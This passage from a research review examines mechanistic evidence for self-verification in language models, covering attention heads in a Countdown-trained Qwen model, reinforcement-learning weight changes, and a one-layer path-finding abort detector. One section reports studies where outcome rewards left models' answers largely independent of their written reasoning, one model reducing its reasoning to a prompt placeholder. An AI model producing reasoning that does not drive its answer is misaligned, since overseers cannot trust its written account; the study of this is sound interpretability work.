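The comparison has limits, because GPT-2 has more than 30,000 connections of this kind, which leaves far more room for alternative circuits than 33 heads do. The Countdown experiment also rules out a second, independent way for the model to accept a solution, since switching off three heads would then have left it working. But many different circuits can depend on the same few parts. Chen and colleagues found many circuits that perform the task in GPT-2, yet cutting the three core connections disables it. Several verification circuits could likewise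 depend on the three heads in layer 17.

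## What reinforcement learning changes in the base model

Qwen2.5-3B had already learned to predict text before it was trained on Countdown, and a head that finds earlier copies of a number helps with almost any text that repeats numbers. The three heads in layer 17 may therefore date from pretraining. If they do, reinforcement learning only had to make the model use an existing check.

### Almost identical weights

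In *Comparing Verification of R1 and Base Models* (March 2025), Lee compared the Countdown model with its base model on the weights that earlier notes had linked to verification, including 29 attention heads and the output vectors of feed-forward neurons. The cosine similarity of these weights before and after training was always 1, and their lengths usually changed by less than 0.00001. Lee inferred that the base model should contain a similar verification mechanism.

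A cosine similarity of 1 leaves more room for change than it seems to. One row of a head's query matrix has 2,048 weights. Suppose that the row has length 1 and that training moves each weight by 0.00005, in a combined direction at right angles to the row. The row's total movement is

$$\delta = 0.00005 \times \sqrt{2048} \approx 0.0023$$

The cosine similarity falls short of 1 by about $\delta^2/2$, or 0.000003, and the length grows by the same amount. Lee's comparison would show no change in either. But the row's product with a hidden state sums 2,048 terms, so if the hidden state's entries have a size of about 1 and all the small changes shift the product in the same direction, it moves by 0.00005 × 2,048, or about 0.1. A shift of that size in a single row has little effect, but the optimiser adjusts every row in the network at once, in whichever directions raise the reward, so the model's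 behavior can change a great deal while each row looks unchanged.

Changes this small are normal for reinforcement learning, which needs low learning rates to stay stable. Rounding hides many of them because models usually run with weights in BF16, a 16-bit number format. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), a single update must exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight's size to change its BF16 value. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008, or about 80 typical steps at the Countdown model's learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Training accumulates smaller steps in a more precise copy of the weights, so a weight's BF16 value can still change after many steps in the same direction.

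*The Path Not Taken* (2025) counts the weights that keep their BF16 value and finds consistently more of them after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. Reinforcement learning can still change most of the weights, however, and in one model with 1.5 billion parameters only 36.3% kept their value.

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds changes in every layer, though not in the normalisation weights. In the 7-billion-parameter models that *Sparsity Curse* (2026) examines, most of the changes are in the intermediate layers. Lee compared only weights already linked to verification, so changes elsewhere could have altered the heads' inputs even if the heads themselves stayed the same.

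### Two tests of the base model

Lee also tested whether the base model depends on the same 29 heads by asking it to judge attempts from the Countdown model. In the printed example, the numbers are 79, 17 and 60, the target is 36, and the attempt is 79 − 60 + 17 = 36. Lee prompted the base model to answer "Yes" or "No" and compared the probabilities of the two words with the heads on and off. In the notes, Lee concludes that both models verify by the same mechanism.

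The test does not fully support that conclusion. The Countdown model writes its verdict directly after the result, but Lee's prompt puts the words "Therefore, the final answer is" between them. The base model must therefore either compare the numbers earlier and carry the outcome forward, or attend to both numbers from the last word. The same heads could matter to both models even if the steps differ. Lee also rescaled the two probabilities to add up to 1, which hides how likely the model was to write either word. The notes mention no test with 29 random heads.

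In the later paper, Lee and colleagues used a test closer to what the Countdown model normally does. They gave the base model five solved puzzles in the Countdown model's layout, followed by a new one. The base model adopted the layout and could solve puzzles in it without any change to its weights. The team then repeated the earlier ablation experiment.

| Model and prompt | 33 heads off | Three heads off |
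|---|---|---|
| Countdown model, puzzle only | near-perfect disruption | near-perfect disruption |
| Base model, five examples and puzzle | near-perfect disruption, counting partial successes | weaker disruption |
| Countdown model, five examples and puzzle | no test | no test |

As before, a partial success means that the model rejects a correct result but still submits it. Some outputs did not follow the layout at all, and Lee and colleagues counted those separately.

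The 33-head result is good evidence that the base model already has a check that depends on target-attending heads, at least when five examples show the form of a verdict. It agrees with the student project on a smaller Qwen model, where a correctness probe worked well before reinforcement learning, although that model had first learned from worked Countdown solutions.

### Whether training concentrated the check

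Lee and colleagues hypothesize that reinforcement learning strengthened a verification mechanism already in the base model and concentrated it in a few heads. This would explain why switching off three heads is enough to disable verification in the Countdown model but not in the base model. They cite a study by Prakash and colleagues in which fine-tuning improved a model's ability to track entities in a text by strengthening a mechanism it already had.

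The paper treats the weaker effect in the base model as a hint that training changed the three heads' weights. But all three are among the 29 heads in Lee's March comparison, which found that the weights hardly changed. Training could still have strengthened the effect if many tiny changes added up, or if changes in earlier layers gave the heads clearer inputs. Alternatively, the three heads may work exactly as they did before, and training may have weakened the contributions of other heads, so that the model can no longer accept a solution without these three.

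The two models had different prompts, so the difference between them may not come from training at all. The base model's five examples contain many verdicts and several other target numbers. The base model could use them to continue a pattern, with the help of heads that the Countdown model does not need for its verdict. The table is missing a test of the Countdown model with the same five examples and without the three heads. If the model still failed in that test, the prompt could not explain the difference.

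The choice of heads also favours the Countdown model, because Lee and colleagues searched for the three heads in that model. A set that works unusually well in one network will tend to work less well in another, even if the check is equally concentrated in both. The base model might have its own set of three or four heads, but Lee and colleagues don't report searching for one.

If a fair comparison still showed a difference, researchers could help locate it by copying the three heads' weights from the Countdown model into the base model, including the key and value matrices that they share with five other heads. The change would lie in those weights if the three heads then became as important as they are in the Countdown model, and elsewhere in the network if nothing happened. For now, the evidence that the base model already had a check is much stronger than the evidence that training concentrated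 it.

### Why Llama gained less than Qwen

If reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model already does, the same training should help some models much more than others. Gandhi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B identically on Countdown. Both started with similarly low scores. Around step 30 of 250, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60%, while Llama reached only about 30%.

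The team had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, count four behaviors in the responses: verification, backtracking (giving up on an approach that fails), setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama. It also showed them more often than Llama-3.1-70B, which is over twenty times its size. Sea AI Lab's *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* examines several families of base models, including Qwen2.5, and similarly finds that the self-reflection DeepSeek highlighted in R1-Zero appears before reinforcement learning.

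To test whether these habits cause the improvement, Gandhi and colleagues primed the models with brief supervised training before reinforcement learning. Each priming set had 1,000 Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was instructed to use only certain behaviors. After priming, Llama improved about as much as Qwen. Two control sets, one with empty reasoning and one with filler of matching length, left Llama at roughly 30 to 35% accuracy. Llama did equally well after priming on wrong solutions that contained the four behaviors as it did after priming on correct ones.

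During reinforcement learning, models primed with all four behaviors came to verify and backtrack more, and to set subgoals and work backwards less. An outcome reward would be expected to select among behaviors in this way because it can only reinforce those that already occur in successful responses. It therefore cannot reinforce checking in a model that never checks its work.

The experiment does not isolate checking, however, because all five sets of behavioral examples contain backtracking. For one set, Claude was instructed to backtrack but never to verify an answer, and priming with backtracking alone also helped. Written checks may therefore be unnecessary, but the model probably still needs an internal comparison, because it can only backtrack sensibly if its hidden states distinguish a miss from a hit.

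Gandhi and colleagues also tested whether the habits could come from text unrelated to Countdown. They selected documents from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, and had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions with worked reasoning. This produced two sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one rich in the four behaviors and one with very few. Llama again improved about as much as Qwen after further pretraining on the first set, but improved little after the second. Differences in pretraining text could therefore explain much of the original gap between the two models.

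The form of the priming text may also matter. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) reports that, in a Countdown experiment with the same Qwen base model, priming on reasoning written as a conversation helped more than priming on a monologue.

All of this evidence concerns what the models write. Llama may already have had heads that can match a result with a target, but rarely have written the series of attempts that would make them useful. Lee's yes-or-no prompt would be an easy way to test this. If the base Llama model judged attempts well, and did worse with its own target-attending heads switched off, then it could already compare results with targets but lacked the habit of searching.

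### New heads or stronger ones

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, argue that training for mathematical reasoning produces new specialised attention heads. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics version of Qwen2.5. To find a model's circuit, they used gradients to estimate how strongly each connection affects the output and kept the 5,000 highest-scoring connections. They call a head "emergent" if it is in the trained model's circuit but not in the starting model's. The starting model's circuit contains 56 heads.

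| Training | Emergent heads |
|---|---|
| Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | 32 |
| Supervised training on OpenR1-Math-220k | 34 |
| GRPO on OpenR1-Math-220k | 19 |
| GRPO on GSM8K | 20 |

In distillation, a model learns to reproduce a larger model's reasoning. The two datasets contain mathematics problems, and the counts come from circuits for AIME questions. Park and colleagues also mapped the circuits every 100 training steps. Under supervised training, most new heads stayed in the circuit. Under GRPO, heads entered and left the circuit, and the number of new heads rose and fell with the reward.

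These counts suggest that reinforcement learning reorganises a network less than supervised training does, but the learning rates also differed. The supervised run used 4 × 10⁻⁵, 40 times the rate of the GRPO run on the same data. Park and colleagues also ran GRPO at 2 × 10⁻⁵, but their table of head counts omits that run.

It is also doubtful that the emergent heads are new. A head that was slightly too weak to be included in the starting model's circuit counts as emergent if training strengthens it slightly. In addition, the starting model's circuit comes from answers that begin with phrases such as "We'll use Python to help us", while a reasoning model's comes from answers that begin "Okay, so I have this problem". Different texts can involve different heads even when the weights are identical, a problem that also affects the comparison between the Countdown model and its base.

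Park and colleagues' own interventions give a better reason for doubt. In the starting model, before any GRPO on GSM8K, they halved the output of heads that emerged during that training. The model's score on the 2024 AIME fell from 13.3% to 3.3%, while its score on MATH, another set of competition problems, rose from 56% to 63%. The AIME drop is only three of 30 problems, so its size is uncertain. But if these effects are real, the heads were already influencing the model's answers before the training that supposedly produced them.

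Switching off emergent heads in the distilled models also gave mixed results. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the 2024 AIME score fell from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem, and the 2025 score fell from 26.6% to 16.6%. In the 7-billion-parameter model, both scores rose. None of these experiments tests verification specifically, so identifying a head as emergent does not show that it takes part in verification.

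Park and colleagues found emergent heads, whereas Prakash and colleagues found a strengthened mechanism. Park and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on the task and the kind of training. Their interpretation of GRPO is close to Lee and colleagues' hypothesis, though, because they describe GRPO as mainly making better use of existing knowledge and pathways. GRPO added many more heads to the circuit in Llama-3.2-1B than in Qwen. Park and colleagues attribute this to Llama's weaker initial mathematical ability, but stress that the link is only a correlation.

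### Whether the written reasoning affects the answer

An outcome reward does not require the answer to depend on the reasoning that comes before it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this dependence by cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer early. Their score, the causal importance of reasoning or CIR, is

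$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k,\, p_T)$$

Here $T$ is the number of reasoning tokens, and $p_k$ is the probability of the model's final answer after only the first $k$ of them. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probabilities are and runs from 0 to 1 with base-2 logarithms.

Suppose a Countdown model finds the solution four-fifths of the way through its reasoning. The probability of the final equation is 0.05 up to that point and 0.95 afterwards. The divergence is about 0.71, so the CIR is 0.8 × 0.71, or 0.57. If the probability had been 0.90 from the first token and 0.95 at the end, the CIR would have been below 0.01, though the reasoning might look equally careful.

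A second score, the sufficiency of reasoning, indicates whether an outside reader could get the answer from the reasoning alone. Yu and colleagues removed the answer from the text and asked GPT-4o-mini to work it out, once with the original question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if both attempts give the same answer.

Researchers applied GRPO to an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B on each of 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks, with 20,000 examples per task. CIR fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, the final CIR was below 0.1, meaning the model's answer was largely determined before it wrote any reasoning. When they repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, the reasoning for one logic puzzle shrank to the words "reasoning process here", a placeholder from the prompt.

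Many of these tasks apparently do not need written reasoning. Models that Yu and colleagues trained to answer directly did about 5 percentage points better on average on the tasks where both scores had ended low. On the other tasks, reasoning gave an 18-point advantage.

CIR rose on Countdown, among other tasks, which is unsurprising because the right equation is hard to name without trying several. But a high CIR does not show that the *verdicts* matter. In the worked example, the whole score could come from writing down the right combination, even if "(this works)" had no effect on what followed. A more specific test would replace "(not 28)" with "(this works)" after a wrong result and record which equation the model submits. The steered traces suggest that it would often submit the wrong one, although steering changed the hidden states in those traces as well as the words.

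Scores before and after training were correlated, at 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for sufficiency, so models whose answers already depended on their reasoning tended to keep that dependence. A small amount of supervised training could also create the dependence. On eight tasks with scores near zero, Yu and colleagues first trained the model on reasoning from a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini. CIR after reinforcement learning was about 0.4 with 64 examples and 0.05 without them. As with Gandhi and colleagues' priming, a few examples changed what reinforcement learning strengthened. Adding CIR to the reward also raised CIR, with about the same accuracy as the outcome reward alone.

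Outcome rewards may also favour one kind of checking over another. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) distinguishes between judging a solution by its final answer and judging it by its full reasoning. During reinforcement learning, the ability to judge final answers improved along with problem-solving, while the ability to judge reasoning tended to decline as problem-solving improved (correlation −0.53). The Countdown model fits this pattern, because it reliably compares its result with the target but doesn't flag wrong sums. The exception in *To Mix or To Merge* is a model trained as an agent, which had to respond to tool feedback after each step. It was good at judging full reasoning, perhaps because its reward depended on noticing when an intermediate step had gone wrong.

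## Detecting an invalid step in a one-layer transformer

The Countdown model compares its result with the target but misses incorrect sums. In *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning*, Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller network to check whether the latest step was allowed, rather than whether the final answer is right. They trained it on supervised examples of errors instead of using reinforcement learning. Because the network has only one layer, they could trace the whole check.

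### Paths through a memorised graph

The task comes from *ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024), which used path-finding as a simple form of planning. The prompt names a starting node and a target node in a directed graph, a set of nodes joined by one-way edges. The model then writes a path from the start to the target, one node per token. The graph never appears in the prompt, so the model has to learn its edges from the paths in its training data.

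This check differs from the one in Countdown. The previous and current nodes are both in the text, but whether the current node may follow the previous one is stored only in the weights. In Lee and colleagues' terms, this check is closer to prior-based than to context-based verification.

Most of the circuit experiments use graphs with 300 nodes. Feng and colleagues number the nodes and include each possible edge from a lower to a higher number with a probability of 0.1, which gives about 4,500 of the 44,850 possible edges. Half of the training sequences are correct paths. Each of the others has a valid beginning, then one step along an edge that does not exist, then a special abort token. For example, if the graph has an edge from 1 to 3 but none from 3 to 5, an error example with 9 as the target would consist of the prompt (1, 9), the path 1, 3, 5, and the abort token. Only the abort token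 counts towards the training loss for these error examples, so the model learns to flag bad steps without learning to make them.

### Why adding two scores is not enough

To choose the next node, a model needs to know only where it is and where it is going. Wang and colleagues showed that a one-layer transformer can do this by adding two scores for each candidate node $k$:

$$\mathrm{score}(k) = M(i,k) + V(t,k)$$

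The first score is high if there is an edge from the current node $i$ to $k$, and the second is high if $k$ can reach the target $t$. Neither score depends on the previous node.

Reinforcement learning does not seem to change this. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, trained a one-layer, single-head model on the same task with two reinforcement learning methods. Attention to the target grew under both methods and passed 95% under Q-learning, which trains the model to predict the future reward of each possible next token. This happened even though the reward subtracted a point for every step along a missing edge. The model could learn to avoid such steps without attending to them afterward. It had no abort token, so it could not have reported an error. The Countdown model may avoid illegal equations in the same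 way.

Judging the last step requires both the previous node $p$ and the current node $i$. The simplest method, which gives each node a score and accepts the step if the sum exceeds a threshold, fails on some graphs with only four nodes. One such graph has edges from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 4, but none from 1 to 4 or from 2 to 3.

| Step | Edge exists | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 → 3 | yes | $f(1) + g(3)$ |
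| 2 → 4 | yes | $f(2) + g(4)$ |
| 1 → 4 | no | $f(1) + g(4)$ |
| 2 → 3 | no | $f(2) + g(3)$ |

The two valid scores add up to $f(1) + f(2) + g(3) + g(4)$, and so do the two invalid ones. If both valid steps scored above a threshold $\theta$ and both invalid steps scored below it, the valid total would be more than $2\theta$ and the invalid total less than $2\theta$. The totals are equal, so no choice of $f$, $g$ and $\theta$ classifies all four steps correctly. Classifying low-scoring steps as valid instead fails for the same reason.

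The argument also applies to Countdown. Suppose the result and the target can each be 62 or 47, so that they match in two of the four possible pairs. A network that only added a score for the result to a score for the target could not give both matching pairs a higher total than both mismatched pairs. Both models therefore need a component that responds to the combination of two items. The two obvious places for one in a transformer are attention, where each share depends on a product of two hidden states, and the feed-forward units, which apply a nonlinear function to a sum.

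### A detector built by hand

Feng and colleagues proved that one layer is enough by setting a network's weights by hand. In their network, two attention heads gather information for a comparison in the feed-forward part. One head attends to the target and copies a list of the nodes that can reach it. The other is a previous-token head, which attends one position back and copies the previous node's list of neighbours. The network doesn't need a head for the current node because that node's token is already in the hidden state.

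The feed-forward part has one detection unit for every node $v$ in the graph, which computes

$$d_v = \max\left(0,\; \mathbf{1}[i = v] + A(p,v) - 1\right)$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[i = v]$ is 1 if the current node is $v$ and 0 otherwise. $A(p,v)$ is 1 if there is an edge from the previous node to $v$ and 0 otherwise. Subtracting 1 means that the unit is active only when both conditions hold. The units' sum is therefore 1 after a valid step and 0 after an invalid one, and the abort token's score is

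$$3c - 6c \sum_v d_v$$

where $c$ is a positive constant that sets how decisive the network is. In the four-node graph, suppose the previous node is 1, whose only neighbour is 3:

| Current node | Unit for node 3 | Unit for node 4 | Abort score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | max(0, 1 + 1 − 1) = 1 | max(0, 0 + 0 − 1) = 0 | −3c |
| 4 | max(0, 0 + 1 − 1) = 0 | max(0, 1 + 0 − 1) = 0 | +3c |

A second group of units, also one per node, chooses the next step. It gives a score of 2c to each neighbour of the current node that can reach the target, and about half that or less to other nodes. The abort token scores +3c by default, so the network aborts unless a valid step lowers that score to −3c. It does not abort at a dead end, where the last step was valid but no continuation reaches the target.

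For a graph with $n$ nodes, the detector uses $n$ units and the whole feed-forward part uses $2n$. Feng and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the number of units $r$ that such a detector needs if it is to work for every possible graph:

$$r = \Omega\left(\frac{n}{\log^2 n}\right)$$

This means $r$ must grow at least in proportion to $n/\log^2 n$, so the detector's $n$ units are within logarithmic factors of the minimum. The proof is a counting argument. With the nodes in a fixed order, each of the $n(n-1)/2$ forward edges can be present or absent, so there are $2^{n(n-1)/2}$ possible graphs. A feed-forward layer with $r$ units has at most about $4rn$ parameters, which limits how many edge sets it can distinguish.

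The bound assumes that the feed-forward part receives only the identities of the nodes and has to store the edges itself. In the hand-built network, the attention head stores the neighbour lists and passes the right one to the feed-forward part. The bound therefore does not rule out a narrower feed-forward part in a transformer whose attention stores some of the edges.

### What the trained networks learned

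A construction shows that a network could work in a certain way, but not that training produces one that does. For the main interventions, Feng and colleagues trained six networks, each on its own 300-node graph. Each network has two heads, a 384-dimensional hidden state, 1,536 feed-forward units and about 1.9 million parameters.

Abort training makes the networks attend more to the previous node. On correct paths in a wider set of graphs than the six main ones, that node received 0.88 times as much attention as the average earlier node in networks without abort training, and 2.52 times as much in networks with it. The increase was much smaller and less certain in networks with 120-entry hidden states. On the six main graphs, the head that attends more to the previous node put 0.58 of its attention there after an invalid step and 0.17 after a valid one.

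To test whether the abort decision depends on this attention, the researchers cut correct paths short and added a node that could not legally come next. They then removed attention to one position at a time and rescaled the remaining attention weights. This is more precise than Lee and colleagues' method of setting a head's whole output to zero, because the head can still attend to the other positions. The table gives the average probability of the abort token. The main head is the one that attends more to earlier positions.

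| Intervention after an invalid step | Target still reachable | All cases |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.987 | 0.997 |
| no attention to previous node, main head | 0.089 | 0.594 |
| no attention to previous node, other head | 0.861 | 0.949 |
| no attention to previous node, both heads | 0.008 | 0.604 |
| no attention to target, both heads | 0.911 | 0.729 |
| no attention to current node, both heads | 0.997 | 0.998 |
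| previous node replaced so that the step is valid | 0.001 | 0.590 |
| no feed-forward output | 0.000 | 0.000 |

In the first column of results, the abort decision depends almost entirely on the previous node. Replacing that node is the strongest test because it changes only one token and leaves every component running. The abort probability falls from 0.987 to 0.001, so the network responds to the relation between the two nodes rather than to something constant that every abort needs. No one has reported a comparable swap for the three heads in the Countdown model.

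The main head's figure of 0.089 has a standard error of 0.086, which is almost as large. This would happen if nearly all the attention to earlier tokens came from the main head in five networks but from both heads in the sixth.

The second column is less clear because the trained networks also learned to abort at nodes that cannot reach the target, which the hand-built network does not do. In about 82% of the test cases, the added node could not reach the target, and the networks still aborted with a probability of 0.72 after the replacement had made the last step valid. Correct paths in the training data never pass through such a node, whereas about 37% of the abort examples end at one. An unreachable target therefore reliably predicted an abort token, although the researchers had labelled only missing edges. The clean result for the edge check comes from the remaining 18% of cases.

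### Where the abort signal appears

Removing the whole feed-forward output also removes everything else the layer contributes, so Feng and colleagues measured how much each part of the network adds to the abort token's score during an ordinary run. All the parts add to one hidden state, and the final normalisation divides the sum by a single number, so the score splits exactly into the contribution from before the feed-forward step and the contribution from that step.

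| Last step | Before feed-forward | Added by feed-forward | Abort score |
|---|---|---|---|
| invalid, target reachable | −0.68 | +29.6 | 29.0 |
| same, with previous node replaced to make it valid | −1.15 | +1.5 | 0.3 |

Almost all of the difference appears in the feed-forward output. Subtracting the score of the best competing node does not change this. The feed-forward output contributes +22.4 to the resulting margin after an invalid step and −10.2 after the replacement.

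The trained networks also work the other way round from the hand-built one. Their units push towards aborting after an invalid step, instead of cancelling a default after a valid one. A unit that computes

$$\max\left(0,\; \mathbf{1}[i = v] - A(p,v)\right)$$

would do this equally well, with the same number of units.

The feed-forward layer clearly produces the signal, but it may not make the whole comparison. Feng and colleagues argue that the hidden state before the feed-forward step is only a sum of information about the nodes, so the nonlinear step is critical. That would be true if the attention shares were fixed, as they are in the hand-built network. In the trained networks they vary, and the main head's shift from 0.17 to 0.58 suggests that attention may already respond to whether the two nodes form an edge. Some of the shift could instead be a response to unreachable targets, which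 are common among the invalid cases.

The number of active units supports the same conclusion. When the target is reachable, 16 of the 1,536 units supply 90% of the feed-forward contribution to the abort score. A detector with one unit per node would use a different unit for each current node, so over many steps the contribution would be spread across hundreds of units. If the same 16 units respond to most invalid steps, they are probably amplifying a difference already present in the attention output.

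The researchers also fitted an additive model, which scores each of the three nodes separately, to the same training labels. After an invalid step, it gave the abort token an average probability of 56.6%, against 99.99% for a trained network. It also put 43.4% of its total abort probability on paths that could still have reached the target, against 0.03% for the trained network. This confirms that separate scores for the three nodes are not enough in practice. But the additive model corresponds to a network with fixed attention, so it cannot show how much of the comparison is performed by attention that varies with the input. Researchers could find out by holding the attention shares at their values from a valid step while the heads read the real tokens of an invalid one. If the abort signal remained, the feed-forward layer would be making the comparison itself.

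### Retrying when the model aborts

A program can use the abort token to discard an attempt and start again from the prompt. Feng and colleagues allowed networks with and without abort training up to 100 attempts per problem. On graphs with 100 to 500 nodes, the larger networks returned a valid path 98.9 to 99.7% of the time with abort training and 95.0 to 98.3% without it. This took fewer than 1.1 attempts per problem on average.

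They also tried the method on Countdown, with three numbers from 1 to 20 and targets up to 100. The model writes one equation for each operation. To make the error examples, the researchers changed the result after an equals sign, so that 14 + 7 = 21 might become 14 + 7 = 23, and put the abort token straight after the wrong result. Half of the changes shifted the result by one to three and half replaced it with a random number, which made it harder for the model to rely on implausible results alone.

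The share of problems solved with retries rose by 8.2 percentage points, from about 41%. The model made 3.7 attempts per problem, compared with 1.1 without abort training, and failed on 51% of problems. It returned wrong arithmetic on 26% of problems and a solution using a number it did not have on 24%, and it ran out of attempts on about 1%.

The second kind of failure is unsurprising, because none of the error examples contained an unavailable number. The wrong arithmetic is more disappointing, because the model had learned to flag it. Part of the reason may be the retry program, which accepts a solution if its last written result equals the target and does not check the arithmetic. Every correct training solution ends with the target, which may encourage the model to write the target after the last equals sign even when the calculation gives a different number. If the target were 30, the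 program would accept a solution ending in 14 × 2 = 30 unless the model produced the abort token. Retrying also selects for undetected errors, because the program keeps sampling until a solution passes both checks.

The gain rose with the proportion of error examples, from 2.2 points with one for every four correct solutions to 11.6 points with four for every correct solution. Even without retries, the model solved 3.0 points more problems when trained on equal numbers of each. The researchers suggest that learning to recognise wrong sums may also have helped the model write correct ones. On graphs, by contrast, abort training did not improve single attempts and often made them slightly worse.

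The circuit analysis does not cover Countdown. An edge check involves two nodes in neighbouring positions, whereas checking 14 + 7 = 23 involves two operands, an operation and a result. So the hand-built detector cannot be applied directly to Countdown, and the networks' attention there might look quite different.

*Step Back to Leap Forward* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that taught Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to write a backtrack token after a Countdown step that could not lead to a solution. Labelling such a step can require searching all possible continuations, while an abort label requires checking only one sum or one edge. The earlier method's loss also covers the correct steps before the error. When Feng and colleagues applied that loss to their own small network, with the same error examples and the same budget of generated tokens, the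 network solved 49.3% of problems, compared with 51.5% with abort training and 43.1% with neither method. Swapping the two methods' search procedures hardly changed these figures, so the difference between the methods comes mainly from the loss.

Checking steps did not catch every error in mazes. The model learned to flag moves through walls, and retries raised the share of valid routes by 9.3 percentage points. But 20 to 23% of the returned routes ended in the wrong place, because the model had not learned to flag wrong endpoints and the retry program for mazes did not compare the endpoint with the target.

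The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a pretrained language model, on Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. With retries, the share of valid plans rose from 70.4% to 93.3%, but the abort-trained model had received nine times as many training updates as the baseline. The gain over a model with the same number of updates was 6.8 percentage points.

### Compared with the Countdown model

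Both the one-layer networks and Lee and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model use attention to retrieve the item that the check depends on, and feed-forward units to promote the words that report the outcome. Blocking that attention disables at least one side of the check in both cases. The evidence for this division of roles is stronger in the one-layer networks, because the researchers changed the retrieved item itself and no other layers could carry the information. It is uncertain in both cases which part makes the comparison, because attention may already do some of it.

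The feed-forward results differ less than they appear to, because the two experiments removed very different shares of the network. Lee and colleagues switched off only the success neurons in the Countdown model, fewer than 1% of its neurons, and the model still favoured "this" after a correct result. Feng and colleagues removed all the feed-forward output from the one-layer network, and it never aborted. Switching off just the 16 leading units in the one-layer network would make the comparison fairer.

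The two models respond differently to losing the information. The Countdown model rejects correct results when its target-attending heads are turned off, while the one-layer network continues as if the step were valid. Even on valid paths, removing both heads' attention to the previous node made an abort more likely than not in only 2.4% of cases. Each model probably defaults to whatever was more common in its training. Most Countdown attempts fail, so the usual verdict is "not". In the graph data, a correct path provides six to eight tokens to learn from and an error example provides only one, so the usual continuation is another node.

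## Errors that small models make when they check during search

When a model checks a result, it can attend to the information it needs, but also to text that should not affect the check. By its seventh attempt, the Countdown model has six rejected attempts in its context, and none of them affects whether the seventh result equals the target. In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested whether small transformers ignore this irrelevant history.

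### The same position reached by different paths

The main task is 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver must make each of 50 variables true or false so that about 200 conditions are all met. The solver sets one variable at a time, works out what follows, and backtracks when it meets a contradiction. Suppose that $v_1$ and $v_2$ cannot both be true, and that a second condition requires at least one of "$v_1$ is false", "$v_2$ is true" and "$v_3$ is false" to hold. Setting $v_1$ to true forces $v_2$ to be false. If the solver then sets $v_3$ to true, it breaks the second condition and has to backtrack.

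The search state consists of the values so far, their consequences and the alternatives already tried. It is a position in the puzzle, not a hidden state of the network. Two searches that reach the same search state have the same possible continuations, so the right decision to continue or backtrack is the same for both, whatever happened earlier.

Phua and colleagues trained transformers with about 6 million parameters to reproduce 5,000 traces from a conventional solver. They used supervised training, with no reinforcement learning. A separate program worked out the consequences of each assignment and exposed contradictions. The model had to choose the next variable and value, and to backtrack when a contradiction appeared.

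The researchers then collected pairs of moments with the same search state but different histories. The model preferred the same action in both moments in only 71.4% of 28,420 pairs from 3-SAT, and in 89.1% of 458 pairs from graph colouring, where neighbouring nodes must get different colours. An action includes the choice of variable, so the preferred action probably changed more often than the check itself did.

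A second test covered only the decision to continue or backtrack, on 1,314 search states. With the history, the model's scores separated contradictions from viable states with an AUROC of 0.944. Removing the history lowered the AUROC to 0.772 and raised the share of contradictions the model missed from 51% to 99%. Part of this effect may come from the unfamiliar layout, since the model had never trained on traces without the history. The paired test avoids that problem because both histories come from real searches.

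### Blocking the earlier steps

To remove the dependence on history, Phua and colleagues used a mask that lets each step attend only to the problem statement and itself. If the position numbering also restarts at every step, the history cannot affect the decision. The masked model chose the same action in every pair.

The table gives the share of 200 test problems solved, averaged over several training runs. For the last column, the researchers discarded the earlier steps and showed the model only the problem and the current search state.

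| Model | Earlier steps kept | Earlier steps discarded |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary attention, whole traces | 16.5% | 4.8% |
| masked attention, whole traces | 28.9% | 93.4% |
| ordinary attention, 100,000 single states | no test | 93.0% |
| small feed-forward network, single states | no test | 99.2% |

An ordinary transformer can therefore learn the task from single states, and the failure comes from training on whole traces. The masked model's 28.9% must have a different cause, because the mask hides the earlier steps even when they are kept. Phua and colleagues attribute it to token positions beyond the range used in training. About 70% of those runs also reached the token limit, which probably contributed.

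The mask makes the check consistent but not more accurate under familiar conditions. The masked model's AUROC was 0.904 with or without the history, while the ordinary model's was 0.944 with the history. The masked model also signaled the search to abandon 9% of viable states, compared with 3% for the ordinary model. The history evidently contains clues that correlate with the right decision, and a model trained on whole traces learns to use them. The solve rates are weak evidence of the transformers' strength as solvers, since the same supporting program solved every problem of this size when it picked variables at random.

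The mask's effect also depends on how the trace is written. When the researchers removed the variables' values from each step, the masked model solved 4.7% of problems and the unmasked model solved 18.2%. A model without the mask can recover some of the missing information from earlier steps.

If the Countdown model has the same weakness, the attempts before a correct result would change how likely it is to accept that result. This is untested. A researcher could take the trace that reaches 28 on its fifth attempt, replace the first four attempts with other failures, and compare the probability of "this" at the last bracket. Deleting the four attempts would be a worse test because it would also remove the copies of the target in their verdicts. Reinforcement learning may not have removed any such dependence on history, since the model was always rewarded for answers it wrote with its own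 earlier output in context.

### Facts scattered across the trace

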